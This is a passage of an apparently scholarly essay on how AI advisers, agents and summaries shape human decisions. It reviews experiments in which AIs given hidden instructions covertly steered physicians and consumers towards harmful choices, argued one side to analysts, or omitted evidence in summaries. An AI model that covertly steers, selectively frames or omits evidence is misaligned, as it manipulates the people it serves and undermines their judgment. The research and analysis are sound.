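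One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden aim, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the best. A third had the same kind of aim and a set of established influence tactics. The hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Even so, more than three-quarters of the participants who met the advisers with hidden aims called them helpful.

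Adding the tactics did not reliably make the advisers more effective, and it may have made them easier to spot. An earlier version of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that, among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those whose adviser used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. People who look for familiar tricks may therefore miss much of the problem.

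The choices were hypothetical, and people may take less care over an imaginary fitness tracker than over a road plan. But experts can be steered in much the same way. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymized cases in their own field. Each physician used a helpful AI and, without knowing it, the same AI under instructions to steer them towards harmful choices. The rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering, and more experienced physicians did not seem clearly better protected. All of them had the authority to refuse the AI's advice, so this is strong evidence that such authority is not enough to protect people from an adviser working against them.

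### Quiet persuasion in everyday use

A much larger experiment had a more reassuring result. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

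The eight weeks of quiet argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could easily be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. (On a broader measure of opinion the quiet argument had a small effect that was statistically significant, but it was about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.)

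The estimated effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never heard about it, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. The estimated effect was also small among people who did hear the arguments, which were usually brief remarks in a conversation about something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a quiet conversation and 212 in the open one.

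Users of the quiet version were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by auditing what a chatbot writes. This supports Pettit's point that fear of losing customers can restrain a company, at least when it tries to change people's political opinions.

These results conflict less with the experiments on hidden aims than they first seem to. Velez's chatbot had to slip its message into conversations about other things, whereas the physicians and the people choosing fitness trackers had asked for help with the decision the AI was trying to influence. The official and Joan also asked for such help, so Velez's result gives people like them little reassurance.

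It also shows that influence can be powerful without being secret. People recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, yet it influenced them much more than the hidden influence did. Someone who objects only to hidden influence would have to accept the larger effect and reject the smaller one. That can be reasonable, because people can question an argument they know about, but the objection is then to how the AI changes people's minds, not how much.

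### What developers and the law forbid

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, draws on all three accounts. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also treats selective emphasis and misleading framing as forms of deception, even if every statement is true. An AI might break these rules by presenting an unexplained list in an order chosen to exploit hurried readers.

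The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should not pursue their own agenda by steering users. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasizing viewpoints selectively. But a model might favour certain plans only because of patterns in its training data, and it is unclear whether that counts as an agenda.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans exploiting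 vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

Putting a favoured plan first would almost certainly be legal, and so would most ordinary nudges. That is sensible for a law with heavy fines, since nobody could obey a ban on all framing. The developers' rules are stricter, but they don't guarantee good conduct. In Mireshghallah's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest difference between wealthier and poorer users.

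### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could test it. They could give officials who face real decisions the same plans in different orders and wordings, without any hidden aim. Afterwards they could show each official the other versions, explain which plan the AI favoured, and ask whether she wanted to change her choice. The experiments with hostile advisers don't test this, because researchers gave the AI a bad option to promote.

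Ordinary framing would be little threat to authorship if the officials chose the same plans whatever the wording, but it would be a serious one if the wording changed many of their choices and they wanted to change back once they had seen the alternatives, even though nobody had tried to manipulate them.

The harder case is an official who would have chosen differently under another wording but is content with her choice after seeing both. No experiment can show which wording left the decision more fully hers. If Joan's two careers were on a par, the official is in a similar position, because the wording settled a choice her values had left open. Being influenced in this way seems a much smaller loss than following a frame she would reject.

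## Whether people judge for themselves when an AI makes suggestions

On the final-choice view, the official is the agent if she judges the plans rather than simply signing whatever the AI ranks first. We can't tell which she did from one signature. But researchers can give many people the same decision, randomly vary which option an AI favours, and count how many choices change with it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial of this kind with professional analysts. The trial tested what *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the usual assumption, that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

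### A trial with coin flips

Fifty people who practise causal inference, the statistics of estimating effects, acted as lead analysts for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized a voluntary advisory service for its farms. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs.

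*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's five decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment (compare farms that joined with those that didn't, allowing for known differences) | Difference-in-differences (compare how much each group changed after the service began) |
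| Which farms to assess | All members | Only the farms that joined |
| How to count them | Every farm equally | Larger producers count for more |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option. The instructions barred it from distorting the data and required it to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported that one. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned side.

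On the four decisions about the analysis, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the figure would have been about 50%. Herdagdelen and her colleagues' main measure compares people whose coins landed differently:

effect of the lean = share choosing an option when the agent favoured it − share choosing it when the agent favoured the other

This would be 0 if the agent had no influence and 100 percentage points if everyone always followed it. It came to 72.

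Already having an opinion gave analysts only modest protection against the agent's influence. Those who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when it disagreed than when it agreed. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent.

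### How early choices settle a later one

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Its lean moved the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation but four decisions about the analysis, so the trial measured this effect less precisely, and the true effect could be zero or quite large.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the analysts kept the important decision for themselves. By the time they reached it, their earlier choices may have left little to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that farms using the service grow 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more on running costs:

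gain in yield per hectare = 6%

gain in yield per unit of cost = 1.06 / 1.05 − 1 ≈ 1%

The service passes the board's test on one measure and fails it on the other. Counting the farms differently can have the same result. Suppose the service raises output by 8% on small farms and 1% on large ones, and that 80 of every 100 farms are small but together grow only a fifth of the crop:

counting every farm equally: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.6%

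counting by production: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%

An analyst who accepts yield per unit of cost as her measure in the first ten minutes may find near the end of the hour that only one recommendation fits her estimate. She can then make that recommendation unprompted and correctly feel that it follows from her analysis.

The results fit this explanation. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which way the agent leaned on the four analytical choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% figure is rough because they did not plan this analysis in advance and four coin flips can land in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts for each combination. But the arithmetic above shows why the agent's leanings should help predict recommendations whenever they depend on an estimate passing a threshold.

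The official's decision has the same structure. If her AI has already defined "dangerous" in terms of deaths and not serious injuries, it may influence her choice among the four plans without favouring any of them.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had chosen the option the agent leaned toward every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

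The 15% figure doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. They had to give reasons for their choices, and a reason for measuring yield per hectare is just as good if it came from an agent. Someone who learned it from a textbook might not mention the textbook either. But a board reading the analysts' explanations would not have learned how much of the analysis the agent had shaped.

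People can also be influenced without any AI and still say they judged for themselves. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

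### How far the result goes

The trial used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. People who know their subject well, like the official who has driven on her city's roads, might start with opinions of their own.

Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 analysts had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, because no plausible change in the analysis could produce an effect that large if there were no real one, but it is more of a reason for caution about borderline results such as the 17-point effect.

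A more important limit is that the researchers told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might argue less forcefully. But it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use the same agent and follow it this often, their studies may agree mainly because of one model's tendencies, and readers would naturally take that agreement as evidence.

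IT之家 also reports serious flaws in method or code in only 6% of the analyses by people who used the agent, compared with 55% of those by people without AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An analyst who gave up the agent to protect her judgment might therefore take longer and produce a worse estimate. These improvements can also make the agent's influence harder to see. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice that an agent chose between two defensible methods, because neither choice is an error.

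An expert can recognize an invalid solution, but when an AI agent picks one of two valid methods, there is no error to recognize, so she may see no reason to stop. This may explain why expertise seems to help in some studies and not in others. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work.

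### Following a good argument

Perhaps the analysts did nothing wrong in accepting the agent's honest arguments for reasonable options. If a colleague convinced the official to count serious injuries as well as deaths, nobody would say she had stopped thinking for herself. On this reading, the 86% mostly shows that the agent argued well.

A coin flip determined which arguments the analysts heard. With the same data and priorities, most of them would apparently have accepted the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. A juror who heard only the prosecution might follow every step of its case and still be unable to judge the defendant. Herdagdelen and colleagues likewise attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position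 nor asked about alternatives.

Accepting the first good argument can still be sensible when time is short and both options are defensible. If neither method was better, the agent might only have settled a choice that the analyst's own views left open. But an analyst can't know that a choice is harmless until she has seen what depends on it, and here it could determine whether the farms kept their advisory service.

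Following a good argument is not deference in itself, but it comes close when the person would have followed an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion and didn't look for one. The trial suggests that this was common, but leaves open whether the analysts weighed the arguments they heard at all. A person who is persuaded has a reason she could defend without the agent, while one who goes along accepts the option because the agent proposed it or because disagreeing would take effort. Repeating the agent's points afterwards doesn't show which happened, since a person can use a borrowed argument as an excuse as easily as a reason.

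Some evidence suggests that people often go along with an AI's suggestions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and made the AI's advice wrong. People with AI available almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. The results were the same whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically.

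When the researchers offered money for right answers and penalized wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less. If the advice had fully convinced them, money should not have had this effect, so some of them must have been following it without much conviction, although the higher stakes may also have led people to think harder about whether it was right. Even with money at stake, people with AI said they didn't know far less often than people without it.

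### Agreeing before thinking

The agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the decisions in the analysts' trial. Herdagdelen and colleagues think many analysts probably had no view yet. Writing researchers have looked more closely at what happens when suggestions come that early.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the experiment about social media that Buijsman and colleagues cite as evidence that people don't notice such influence. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad, even if the writer disagreed.

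Both the writers' posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their opinions in a later survey shifted towards the assistant's side. The shift in the posts might be explained by accepting a suggestion being easier than typing, but that doesn't explain the shift in the survey, which showed no suggestions. The writers may have been persuaded partly by reading their own posts.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used a similar assistant to find out how this happens. They showed 19 people a replay of their writing sessions immediately afterwards and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

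In the standard theory, a writer searches her memory for ideas, puts them into words and then evaluates the result. With the AI assistant, people often began by evaluating. A suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, before they had finished working out what they thought. They asked themselves whether they agreed with it and, if they did, developed the idea further. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

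The writers did not notice this influence. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, just as the official can reject all four plans. But deciding whether you agree with a suggestion is easier than working out what you think, and people can sincerely agree with many things they would never have thought to say. Bhat and colleagues compare such assistants to agenda-setters. The comparison seems apt, although a political agenda-setter usually has to keep an issue off the list, whereas an assistant may have the same effect just by mentioning a different issue first.

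In both studies, the researchers used an old model that they had deliberately made opinionated, on a subject about which many people have only loose opinions. An assistant that suggested arguments on both sides might influence people's conclusions less, but it would still interrupt them before they had finished thinking.

### Showing the choices an agent made

If people don't think of alternatives themselves, designers could show them some. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets. The agent gives the lower price for state residents because it assumes that all the pupils live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website and finds it correct, but the check doesn't reveal the agent's assumption, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival because some pupils live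 elsewhere.

They tested a remedy with 48 novice analysts. Each looked at results on two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. For one question, the analyst saw a single defensible analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the most extreme. For the other, the analyst saw three or nine defensible analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. The analysts gave estimates before and after, which let the researchers calculate how much weight they gave to what they saw:

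weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.5. Seeing alternatives reduced the weight people gave to extreme results by about 0.28, which is a large effect. Their final estimates also tended to be closer to the middle of the defensible results. Without such help, only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative model or variable when the researchers asked what they would try next.

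People also found the task more demanding when they saw alternative analyses, and they spent about 138 seconds longer on the results. Nine analyses offered little clear advantage over three. About two-thirds of the participants preferred having the alternatives. But at least one picked the analysis that best matched what they already believed, so seeing more options doesn't guarantee that someone will judge them fairly.

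In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea while the agent was still working. Ten of the 12 daily users they interviewed said they often watched their agents to catch mistakes, but most found the record of the agent's work hard to follow. One said, "I basically trust it." The researchers built a side panel called Sidecar, which shows "decision cards" for choices that the user's request left open. When someone asks for a web page to organize a shared meal, for example, a card shows that the agent has to choose a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring.

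Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) reports that Sidecar helped people notice gaps in their own instructions in a test with 16 participants. Time away from the agent's tab fell from 35% to 13% of the wait, and the median rating for considering alternatives that people would not have thought of rose from 4.0 to 6.0. The rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5.0. Sidecar also offered suggestions and a place to chat, so the cards may not account for all of the benefit.

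Some of this extra effort is unavoidable, because judging a choice takes more work than not knowing about it. But these displays have the same weakness as Koralus's questions, since someone has to choose what goes into them. Experts worked out the alternatives for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but an agent that writes its own cards could leave out the parking rule.

A card might not have helped the farming analysts either. They already knew that they had to choose a measure and a method, and they could remember what they had chosen. But they had not been given the case for the other option, or warned that it might reverse their recommendation. A display of the results under each option would have given them that warning. The researchers who ran the trial also suggest that agents could give the best argument for each side, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

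### Persuaded or going along?

A new trial could test whether the agent persuades analysts or they just go along with it. The trial would use the same farming task and still assign the agent's side by coin flip, but it would vary what the agent provides to different analysts.

| What the agent provides | If its arguments persuade people | If people go along |
|---|---|---|
| A preference with no reasons | Little effect | Large effect |
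| Reasons for one option, but no preference | Large effect | Little effect |
| A preference with a reason that doesn't fit the data | Little effect | Large effect |
| The best case for both options, then a preference | Depends on which case people find stronger | Large effect |

A large effect from a bare preference would not prove that people were lazy, because it can be reasonable to trust an agent with a good record. To deal with this, the researchers could tell half of the analysts in each group that a coin had chosen the agent's side. The preference would then carry no information about which option was better, while the arguments would be exactly as good as before. Analysts who had been relying on the agent's judgment should stop following it, and those whom the arguments had persuaded should mostly continue. (Some might resist merely because the announcement made them suspicious, so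 the version with reasons that don't fit would be a useful comparison.)

A week later, everyone could analyse data from another cooperative without an agent. Suppose the agent had recommended difference-in-differences because the farms that joined had been improving at the same rate as the others before the service began. In the new data, the farms that joined would have been improving faster. Analysts who had understood the agent's reasoning should see that it no longer holds and reconsider the method. Those who had only learned which method the agent recommended would probably use it again.

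## What AI summaries leave out and how that moves judgment

When an AI agent argues for one option, people can question its argument. The official's two-page summary may not argue for anything, but even if every sentence in it is true, it could leave her with a different opinion from the one she would have formed by reading all 400 documents.

### Steering without a false sentence

If the documents average 2,000 words and the summary is 1,000 words long, the AI has to leave out more than 99.8% of the text. It also has to decide what comes first, how much space to give each subject, and how firmly to state each finding.

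| | In the 400 documents | In the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Cameras cut deaths in three towns and made no difference in four | Cameras cut deaths in three towns |
| Order | Residents mention noise, parking and danger to children equally often | Noise comes first and danger to children last |
| Emphasis | Two long reports on injured cyclists and a short one on bus delays | A sentence on cyclists and a paragraph on buses |
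| Changed certainty | Deaths fell in two towns after they lowered speed limits, but traffic fell too | Lower speed limits reduce deaths |

Nothing in the right-hand column is plainly false. Even the last entry is hard to call false, because it omits where deaths decreased and by how much.

AI summaries do leave out information and make findings sound more certain than their sources do. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, notes that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI-written summaries of patients' records. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their scientific sources. They looked for summaries that dropped the numbers from a finding, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. Three of the models broadened conclusions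 in 26–73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the newer models in the comparison tended to do worse than the older ones, so later models may not fix the problem on their own. An AI can also pick up excess certainty from its sources. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

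*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) examined four models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. On average, the summaries changed the source's overall tone (positive, neutral or negative) in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94%, the summary resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle.

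Most of the changes in tone were to or from neutral, and reversals were rare. Tone is also a rough measure of framing, since a summary could stay neutral while leaving out every mention of cyclists. Another model classified the texts, so some of the changes may be its mistakes. The models tested were also small or old. The result is still good evidence that summaries change the framing of their sources, but it doesn't reliably show how often current models do this.

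### The prosecutor's investigation

A careful reader who allows for the summariser's aims may still gain little protection, as a well-known example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows.

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor can choose what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run), but he must report the result honestly and in full.

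If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he finds out the truth in every case, she convicts 30%. He does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones:

chance of guilt when the result points to guilt = 30 / (30 + 3/7 × 70) = 30 / 60 = 50%

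That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100. The prosecutor can't do better, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and there are only 30 guilty people:

highest conviction rate = 30% / 50% = 60%

The judge reasons correctly. She knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions. But she gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she could have acquitted everyone and been right 70 times out of 100. With it, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. The voter in the setter model likewise votes sensibly and ends up no better off than with the fallback.

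### When the reader doesn't know the rule

The official is usually in a weaker position than the judge, because she doesn't know how the AI chose what to include. Suppose 30% of the plans that reach her are good, and she approves any plan that is at least as likely to be good as bad. If she knew which analyses the AI ran and how often bad plans passed them, the AI could get her to approve at most 60% of the plans. But if she wrongly believed that only good plans pass, the AI could choose analyses that every plan passes. She would then approve all of them, although 70% were bad.

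The official could instead distrust the summary completely. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same judge facing a prosecutor who is free to report whatever he likes. The judge ignores him and acquits everyone, which protects her from manipulation but lets the guilty go free. An official who ignored her summary would again have 400 documents to read.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also has to choose his investigation before he knows the result, whereas an AI can read all the evidence before choosing what to report. Suppose ten studies found that cameras reduced deaths by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 14 and 16%, an average of 6%. A summary that mentions only the three largest effects gives an average of 13%. An official who knew that the summary had been selected this way could work out that none of the other seven studies found more than 9%, so the average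 of all ten can't exceed 10.2%. If she didn't know, she might reasonably take the three studies as typical and believe 13%.

Experiments suggest that many people do not correct for missing evidence even when they could. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) found that some participants allowed fully for how their information had been selected, while many formed beliefs as if what they hadn't seen didn't exist. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), informed senders chose which true evidence to show a receiver. Choosing favourable evidence often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did, and some receivers did not fully allow for this selection.

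### How summaries move readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of selection. In a preregistered experiment, 2,004 American adults looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Some people saw only the results, while others also saw a 100-word AI summary of them that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

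The summaries added no information to the page, yet they moved attitudes by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale in the direction they leaned. Summaries of harms also changed people's intentions and policy support by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

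These are modest effects from a few minutes' reading, and participants couldn't click on the results to learn more. The researchers had also told the AI to be one-sided, which most real summaries are not. But the participants had the other side in front of them, while the official would have to look for it in 400 documents.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do read the original material. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Everyone read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had rewritten each of Amazon's summaries into a positive and a negative version.

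A summary moved attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first or second, and when the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. So the reviews could largely correct a first impression from a summary.

The participants also seem to have underrated the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more in about 27–28%. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and it may overstate the problem. If a summary comes first and the reviews then agree with it, the whole change counts as the summary's effect, even though the reviews alone might have had the same effect. Participants who called the reviews more helpful may also have meant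 that they would have believed the reviews over the summary if the two had disagreed.

### Compared with what?

Even so, the official is no worse off for having a summary, because she would not have read everything without one. At 20 minutes each, 400 documents would take her more than three working weeks. She would probably read a few, and might well choose the ones that already interested her.

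In 21 studies with 9,906 people, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people tended to choose search terms that matched what they already believed, even when they sincerely wanted to learn. Participants told to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favourable opinions of nuclear energy than those told to search for "nuclear energy is bad".

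A summary can widen what such people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website. Some got ordinary results, while others also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With the AI answers, the effective number of topics a typical reader consumed rose from 4.6 to 5.6, counting topics in the answers themselves. The range of articles that individuals opened did not clearly differ. Lee and colleagues caution that an answer can cover more topics and still omit qualifications or hide disagreement. The summary might introduce the official to bus delays, which she would never have looked up, but leave out the four towns where cameras made no difference.

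Her staff could write the summary instead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries were still more informative and more faithful to their sources than AI ones, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the conclusions in medical experts' summaries were not significantly broader than those in the original articles. But those were careful summaries of short texts, and a tired assistant with 400 documents and a deadline might do much worse than an AI.

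One advantage of reading ten of the documents herself is that she knows she hasn't read the other 390. A summary of all 400 gives her no such reminder, so she may be better informed on average but have less idea of what she doesn't know.

### Links, extra summaries and the other side

Developers often add links so that readers can check a summary against its sources, but few people use them in ordinary searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 American adults for a month in 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The Washington Post's readers clicked on cited articles far more often, perhaps because they had come to read the news.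 An official who has to defend a budget might also click more often.

Links can also reassure people who don't follow them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when the links and citations were wrong or invented. A more basic limitation is that links lead only to what the summary includes. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text in the summary to inspect.

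It would help more to start from the sources and list what the summary lacks. Lin's OmitEHR does this for hospital records. It learns which sentences doctors used to include in their own summaries, then shows similar sentences that an AI summary has missed, for 3 to 13 cents a summary. But it would also learn to overlook what the doctors overlooked, much as a shortlisting AI trained on timid councils' plans would never propose removing parking. A second AI used as a checker won't necessarily catch omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a checker already in use on medical notes whose instructions explicitly told it not to flag them.

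The official could also ask several AI systems for summaries. Suppose each leaves out 30% of the important facts. If their omissions were independent, three summaries would all miss the same fact only rarely:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But suppose that a fifth of the facts are of a kind that every system leaves out, and each system misses 12.5% of the rest independently. Each still misses 30% in total, but now the three together miss far more:

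0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

Some evidence suggests that AI models share the same gaps. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public opinions. On two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else. The gap was at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models did not erase these opinions. But because every model had the gap, a second or third summary would be unlikely to correct it. Residents with an unusual complaint about a junction might do better if the official read some letters at random.

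Finally, the city could require every summary to include the case for the other side. A brief mention is probably not enough. When Leung and Urminsky showed people ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions, people's beliefs moved in the direction of the question even though the answers mentioned the opposite view. Broader search results and chatbot answers did more to change beliefs, but prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had little effect. This suggests that giving the other side substantial space in the summary would work better than telling the official to keep an open mind. However, equal space can create false balance. If 39 studies favour lower speed limits and one doesn't, giving each side a page would also mislead the official, unless the summary included the number of studies on each side.

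### Whether readers recover what is missing

In the experiments so far, nobody had to notice that something was missing and look for it, as the official would have to. Xu and colleagues put the omitted side on the same page, and Wang and colleagues gave people the reviews.

A test could give officials the same file of documents with different summaries. One summary would include a study showing that cameras stop saving lives after a year, and another would leave it out. Some of the officials with the incomplete summary would have no access to the file. Others would have links, three summaries or a required case against each plan. The researchers would compare how often each group chose cameras with how often people chose them after the complete summary:

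share recovered = 1 − (gap with the remedy / gap without it)

If 30% chose cameras after the complete summary and 70% after the incomplete one, the gap would be 40 points. If links reduced the 70% to 60%, the gap would fall to 30 points, so links would have removed a quarter of the omission's effect. Another group should get the file and the same amount of time but no summary. If this group missed the study and chose cameras as often as the group given the incomplete summary, that summary would have done no harm compared with reading alone.

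Afterwards, the researchers could give the missing study to everyone who hadn't found it and let them choose again. If these officials chose cameras about as often as people who had the complete summary from the start, their only problem would have been not finding the study. If they still chose cameras more often, the summary would have given them an opinion that the missing evidence couldn't fully change. Wang's results make the first outcome more likely, at least for people with no stake in their earlier choice. An official who had already announced the cameras might be harder to persuade.

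## Whether setting the problem and the goals is enough

Many people accept that an AI can influence a person through its shortlists, arguments and summaries, but still say that the person decides because she sets the goal. On this view, the official wanted fewer road deaths, and the AI only helped her achieve that. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) similarly describes AI-assisted mathematics as work in which human researchers "still set the agenda". This defence depends on how much of the decision a stated goal settles, and on whether the goal stays the same while the AI works towards it.

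### From an aim to a problem

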